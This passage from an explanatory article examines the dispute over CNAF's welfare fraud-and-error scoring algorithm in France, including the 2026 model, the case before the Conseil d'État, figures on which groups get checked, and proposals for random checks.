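CNAF has also promised to track who gets checked, by gender, nationality, disability and other characteristics. It will compare the model's results with those from a random draw and from choosing the households that receive the most money. Those comparisons would supply much of the evidence the agency lacked in 2023.

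### How much the score is used

CNAF often stresses that the score accounts for less than 1% of all checks. In 2024 it led to 166,000 of the 31.5 million checks, but 92% of the 31.5 million were automatic corrections from data exchanges. Thomas Desmoulins, who runs CNAF's anti-fraud department, says the score accounts for 6.5% of checks by staff. The official figure for on-site checks is 46%.

Even the 46% is uncertain. CNAF also writes that a third of the 166,000 checks took place on site. That would be about 55,000, or 61% of the year's 91,000 on-site checks, while 46% would be only about 42,000.

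Both figures are below the "nearly seven in ten" that Lighthouse Reports gave in 2023. The number of score-based checks had since fallen, from about 254,000 in 2021, so the older and newer shares may each be right for their own period. The decline may not last, because CNAF expects prefilled declarations to make many other checks unnecessary and plans to shift staff towards score-based checks and serious fraud.

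In 2024, 7% of score-based checks ended in a finding of fraud, which supports CNAF's claim that the tool mostly looks for mistakes.

### Grivel's testimony in 2026

On 28 January 2026 Grivel testified under oath to a committee of inquiry into social security budgets. This time the deputies were concerned that the agency detects too few errors. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 13* (2026), they ask why the Cour des comptes has not certified the family branch's accounts for three years running, and cite €6.3 billion in overpayments and underpayments that nobody will ever detect.

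Grivel mentioned algorithms only briefly. He said they help the CAFs find high-risk situations, so the agency detects more overpayments with fewer checks. With limited staff, he argued, it was rational to start where the risk was highest. He put the overpayments detected in 2024 at €1.7 billion, but according to CNAF's note, about a quarter of that total is money owed to recipients.

Grivel mostly argued for reducing the need for checks. He estimated that 60% of quarterly declarations for the prime d'activité had contained an error, whereas recipients now approve 96% of prefilled declarations unchanged. Prefilling does not yet cover self-employed earnings or maintenance, so some of the risk will remain. He acknowledged that home checks intrude on people's private lives and that most of those who struggle with them have simply misunderstood the system. He told the deputies that it made more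 sense to fill in the forms for honest people than to keep them under constant watch.

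## The critics' case and the points in dispute

Critics of the score largely agree with Grivel about the forms. Associations on CNAF's ethics committee want simpler rules and more help with declarations, according to CNAF's October 2025 minutes. They disagree with the agency about whether it may use a household's risk of error to decide who gets checked.

### From the first protests to the Conseil d'État

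Daniel Lenoir, the former CNAF director, voiced his doubts in the December 2023 series. Stéphane Troussel, head of the council of Seine-Saint-Denis, a poor département next to Paris, referred the algorithm to the Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights ombudsman. In February 2024 associations sent an open letter to the prime minister, Gabriel Attal. The deputy Catherine Couturier raised the possibility of compensating recipients in a written question to the government, *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, which relied on La Quadrature's analysis of November 2023.

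Fifteen organisations then asked CNAF to stop scoring. Its director did not answer, which French law treats as a refusal, and on 15 October 2024 the organisations challenged that refusal before the Conseil d'État in case no. 498440. They want the court to annul the refusal and order CNAF to end the scoring. Ten more organisations, including the CGT trade union and AlgorithmWatch, filed a brief in support in November 2025. They are formally interveners, but La Quadrature, which announced their intervention in January 2026, counts 25 organisations as claimants.

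In *Mémoire en réplique*, a court filing of 10 December 2025, the claimants' lawyer, Alexis Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, lists Lighthouse's methodology for the French investigation among the exhibits. He credits it to Manon Romain, Adrien Sénécat, Soizic Pénicaud, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, but doesn't say which part of the work Braun did.

According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the Conseil d'État told the claimants that written arguments would close at the end of January 2026, and the claimants expected a hearing that spring. As of early December 2026, there is no confirmation that the hearing took place and no known ruling. La Quadrature wants the judges to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation would apply across the EU.

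### Fraud or error

CNAF says publicly that it uses the score mostly to find mistakes, and the model's training target supports this claim. But according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the agency presents the scoring in court as part of the fight against fraud.

The label matters legally because judges have to weigh the intrusion against its purpose, and the claimants argue that fighting benefit fraud has constitutional weight in France while recovering overpayments does not. CADA, the document-access commission, also let CNAF withhold the current code on the ground that the scoring could expose fraud. The claimants reply that fraud requires intent, and that none of the known variables is designed to detect it. They regard the frauds that score-based checks uncover as a side effect.

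In an earlier study for CNAF, quoted in the filing, Dubois and colleagues found that inspectors tended to presume fraud when a file had a high score. One CAF employee said colleagues reasoned that if they were there, something must be wrong and they had to find it. These interviews predate the present model and don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a score built to find errors can still put a household under suspicion of fraud.

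### Whether higher risk justifies more checks

Both sides accept that complicated benefits produce more errors. CNAF treats this as a reason to check the people who receive them. The claimants answer that lawmakers made the rules complicated, and that the state can't use that complexity to justify disadvantaging poorer people.

In October 2025 CNAF's statistics department gave the ethics committee *Les personas*, a study of the households with the highest scores. The claimants' filings are the only known source for its detailed results. The table gives some of the filings' figures for the 2018 model.

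| Group | Share of all households, 2024 | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of score-based checks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receives the prime d'activité | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Receives housing aid | 41% | 63% | 65% |
| Receives three or more benefits | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| Main recipient unemployed | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| Single mother | 14% | 40% | 45% |
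| Single father | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Receives the allowance for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Two adults, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% |

In January 2026 CNAF told the court that the study was not reliable or significant. That is hard to accept, because CNAF's own statisticians produced the figures, which cover all recipients rather than a sample, and the last column counts checks that the CAFs actually started.

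The figures also complicate CNAF's explanation. The agency told the ethics committee that the prime d'activité carries a higher risk of error than the RSA, yet RSA recipients are over-represented among the top scores by a factor of nearly four, and prime d'activité recipients by a factor of less than two. Households that combine the RSA with irregular earnings may account for much of this, but the quoted figures don't show those households separately.

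The random surveys make single parents the clearest test. Single-parent households make up 16% of households and received 49% of score-based checks, so they were about five times as likely as other households to get one. They were only about twice as likely to have the kind of overpayment the model is meant to detect (31%, against roughly 15.5% for everyone else).

The gap widens because CNAF ranks households by risk and inspectors start at the top of the list, instead of checking households in proportion to their risk. A moderate difference in average risk then becomes a large difference in checks. CNAF's working group expected single parents to make up about half of the checks if the CAFs checked the top 1% of files, and 40–43% if they checked the top 5%. It presented the second case as less concentrated, but the number of single-parent households checked would quadruple, from 69,000 (50%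 of 138,000 checks) to 276,000 (40% of 690,000).

One participant in the ethics committee pointed out that no algorithm can satisfy every standard of fairness at once. Inspectors who treat equal scores equally will check single parents far more often than others, but to check both groups at the same rate, they would have to skip some single parents with higher scores than people they do check. The survey results justify some extra checks on single parents, but not, by themselves, a fivefold difference.

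CNAF told the committee that checks should not be seen only as a punishment, since staff can also help people understand their mistakes. Participants asked for a comparison between targeted checks and a campaign to prevent overpayments. CNAF replied that it was still analysing what caused the overpayments. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether better help would make many of the checks unnecessary.

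### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination or neither

A French law of 27 May 2008 prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex, family situation, disability and economic vulnerability. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

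**Economic vulnerability.** CNAF argues that being a student, being out of the labour force or receiving housing aid is not a protected characteristic. The claimants say that these indicate economic vulnerability, and that any protected criterion that raises the score is direct discrimination. CNAF replies that it needs the same information to calculate benefits. The claimants consider this irrelevant because using a family's income to calculate its benefits doesn't disadvantage the family, but using it to send an inspector does.

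The claimants' distinction makes sense, but their test would prohibit almost any targeted check on means-tested benefits. CNAF's working group saw the same difficulty and concluded that the only alternative to economic variables was to choose files at random.

**Single parenthood and sex.** EU judges have found direct discrimination where a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. The claimants apply this to single parents, since about 95% of those on benefits are women. The study's figures weaken this argument, because single fathers were at least as over-represented as single mothers, although rounding makes the fathers' exact rate uncertain. This suggests that the model responds to raising children alone, whatever the parent's sex. The claim of indirect discrimination is stronger, because women head nearly all the single-parent households affected. Family situation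 is also a protected ground, so the claimants don't need to prove a link with sex.

**Disability.** The claimants' most direct evidence is the 2014 code, in which one variable raised the scores of AAH recipients who worked. They add that receiving the AAH reveals an incapacity of at least 50%, which makes it health information with special protection under EU law. Their evidence on later models is weaker. They quote the 2025 study's finding that families with a disabled child were moderately over-represented, but they quote no figure for the AAH.

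CNAF's study also found foreign nationals over-represented, even though the agency says it excluded nationality from the 2026 model. Leaving nationality out does not remove a disparity if foreign and French nationals differ in income, family size or type of benefit. It is not known whether those differences explain the whole gap. The working group asked CNAF to analyse nationality and disability as it had analysed single parenthood.

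Much of the dispute depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the 2008 law, claimants must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then show an objective justification. CNAF says this rule doesn't apply where no identified victim has sued. The claimants cite EU judgments that let associations rely on the rule without an identified victim.

The Défenseur des droits supported the claimants on this point in observations sent to the court on 3 October 2025, which are also known only through the claimants' filings. It found that their evidence raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, and that the court could not expect them to produce details of a model whose code CNAF kept secret. It concluded that CNAF had not shown that checking protected groups more heavily was necessary and appropriate, and so had not disproved indirect discrimination.

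La Quadrature overstates this opinion when it says that it "confirmed" serious discrimination. The quoted conclusion is that CNAF failed to prove its case. The claimants' lawyer also writes that the Défenseur des droits found no legitimate aim, but in the same conclusion the Défenseur calls sound management of public money and the fight against fraud legitimate objectives. The dispute is over whether CNAF needs this method to achieve them.

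### Proportionality and automated decisions

CNAF calculates more than 13 million scores a month from data on more than 32 million people. In 2024 it used them to start about 166,000 checks, roughly one for every thousand scores. The claimants argue that this is too much personal data for finding overpayments. They question why CNAF needed to count a person's emails or logins, and deny that efficiency alone can justify the intrusion. CNAF told the court that its variables were directly linked to the purpose, but it has since dropped almost all such data from the new model.

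The other data protection argument concerns Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision when others rely heavily on the result. A system can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a human makes the final choice.

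CNAF says that inspectors don't see the scores themselves. As evidence that a person decides whether to check a file, it gave the court a table showing the share of files at each score level that the CAFs had checked within twelve months. They had checked 28% of files with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, 54% between 0.7 and 0.8, 60% between 0.8 and 0.9, and 63% above 0.9. CNAF emphasises that many high-scoring files went unchecked, while the claimants focus on how the share checked rises with the score.

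The jump at 0.7 suggests that the score strongly affects a household's chances of a check, though it doesn't alone determine whether one happens. The claimants also object that the table combines all the CAFs, whose thresholds differ, and mixes visits with requests for documents. CNAF's own working group warned that if a court found the score decisive, it could treat the score as an automated decision even though an inspector is involved.

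CNAF's position is weaker on the effects of a check. It told the court that opening a check merely requires the recipient to respond to an inspector's requests. The Défenseur des droits rejected this and described checks as worrying, intrusive and potentially stigmatising.

Even if Article 22 applies, French law allows some automated administrative decisions. The claimants say this exception doesn't cover the score, because nobody signs it or notifies the recipient. French administrative law and the GDPR define "decision" differently, and the claimants consider the score only a preparatory step under the first but a decision under the second. CNAF replied in January 2026 that only an administrative act could count as a decision under the GDPR.

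### The objections to the 2026 model

The new model raised a practical problem for the lawsuit because the claimants had challenged a 2024 refusal that concerned the previous model. In Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations*, filed on 30 January 2026, the claimants ask the judges, as a fallback, to end the scoring from 1 January 2026 on the ground that the new version is also unlawful. They had requested the code of the retired 2018 model two days earlier.

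The claimants argue in the filing that the same groups remain over-represented under the new model. They also list the variables they consider directly discriminatory, many of which concern benefits. Receiving between €200 and €1,400 a month in benefits multiplies the odds of an overpayment by 1.5 in the sub-model for months before prefilled declarations and by 1.8 in the sub-model for later months. Having a child over 16 who does not work multiplies the odds by 1.6 in the sub-model for the earlier months. The claimants say the first variable discriminates on the basis of economic vulnerability and the second on the basis of family situation.

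The list covers only variables that raise the score and omits several that lower it, including having a guardian manage the file, which must reduce some disabled recipients' scores. The working group also found that 98% of single parents are in the reference category of the variable for the main recipient's and partner's work, where the variable neither raises nor lowers the score. The overall disparity is still large. Single parents make up 43% of the top 5% of scores in the earlier sub-model, the same share as under the 2018 model, and 40% in the later one.

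No later reply from CNAF is known. In its brief of 20 January, sent five days after it published the new code, CNAF did not mention the new model. It did acknowledge that the targeting "by construction" falls more on low-income households than on better-off ones, and less on those with no income at all. The claimants take this as an admission of indirect discrimination. CNAF would call it a description of where errors occur, so the court still has to decide whether the disparity is justified.

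### What random checks would change

An Assemblée nationale amendment signed by Dominique Voynet and other deputies would require random selection when nothing suggests fraud. CAFs could not take family situation, income or receipt of a particular benefit into account. Every household would then face the same chance of a check, including those whose scores are now too low to trigger a score-based check. Single parents would account for about 16% of these checks instead of 49%.

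The cost can only be estimated roughly. CNAF's recent surveys suggest that about 30,000 of 166,000 randomly chosen households (the number of score-based checks in 2024) would have a large, lasting overpayment. At the 35% success rate CNAF reported for score-based checks since 2019, the same number of checks would find about 58,000 households with something to repay. If each of the 28,000 missed households owed the earlier average of €2,300, the CAFs would miss about €65 million a year, or about 5% of the overpayments they detected in 2025.

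That figure could be too high, because the surveys leave out small debts that random checks would also find. It could be too low, because the surveys used fuller investigations than most score-based checks. Random selection would also mean checking more people who have nothing to repay. CNAF's promised comparison with a random draw should give a better answer.

The claimants suggest that staff instead identify specific patterns of serious fraud without using discriminatory criteria. CNAF warned its ethics committee that relying on inspectors' choices could introduce the inspectors' own biases. The figures from before national scoring support some caution, since single parents were already over-represented in home checks.

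Police reports can also trigger a check. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate lawsuit over the exchange of information between police and welfare agencies, which it says leads to several thousand CAF checks a year. A former CAF inspector told the association that colleagues sometimes noted the number plates of cars outside a home and asked police who owned them, to find out whether a recipient, usually a woman, really lived alone. The deputies' amendment would probably leave many of these checks in place, because it requires random selection only where there is no information pointing to fraud.
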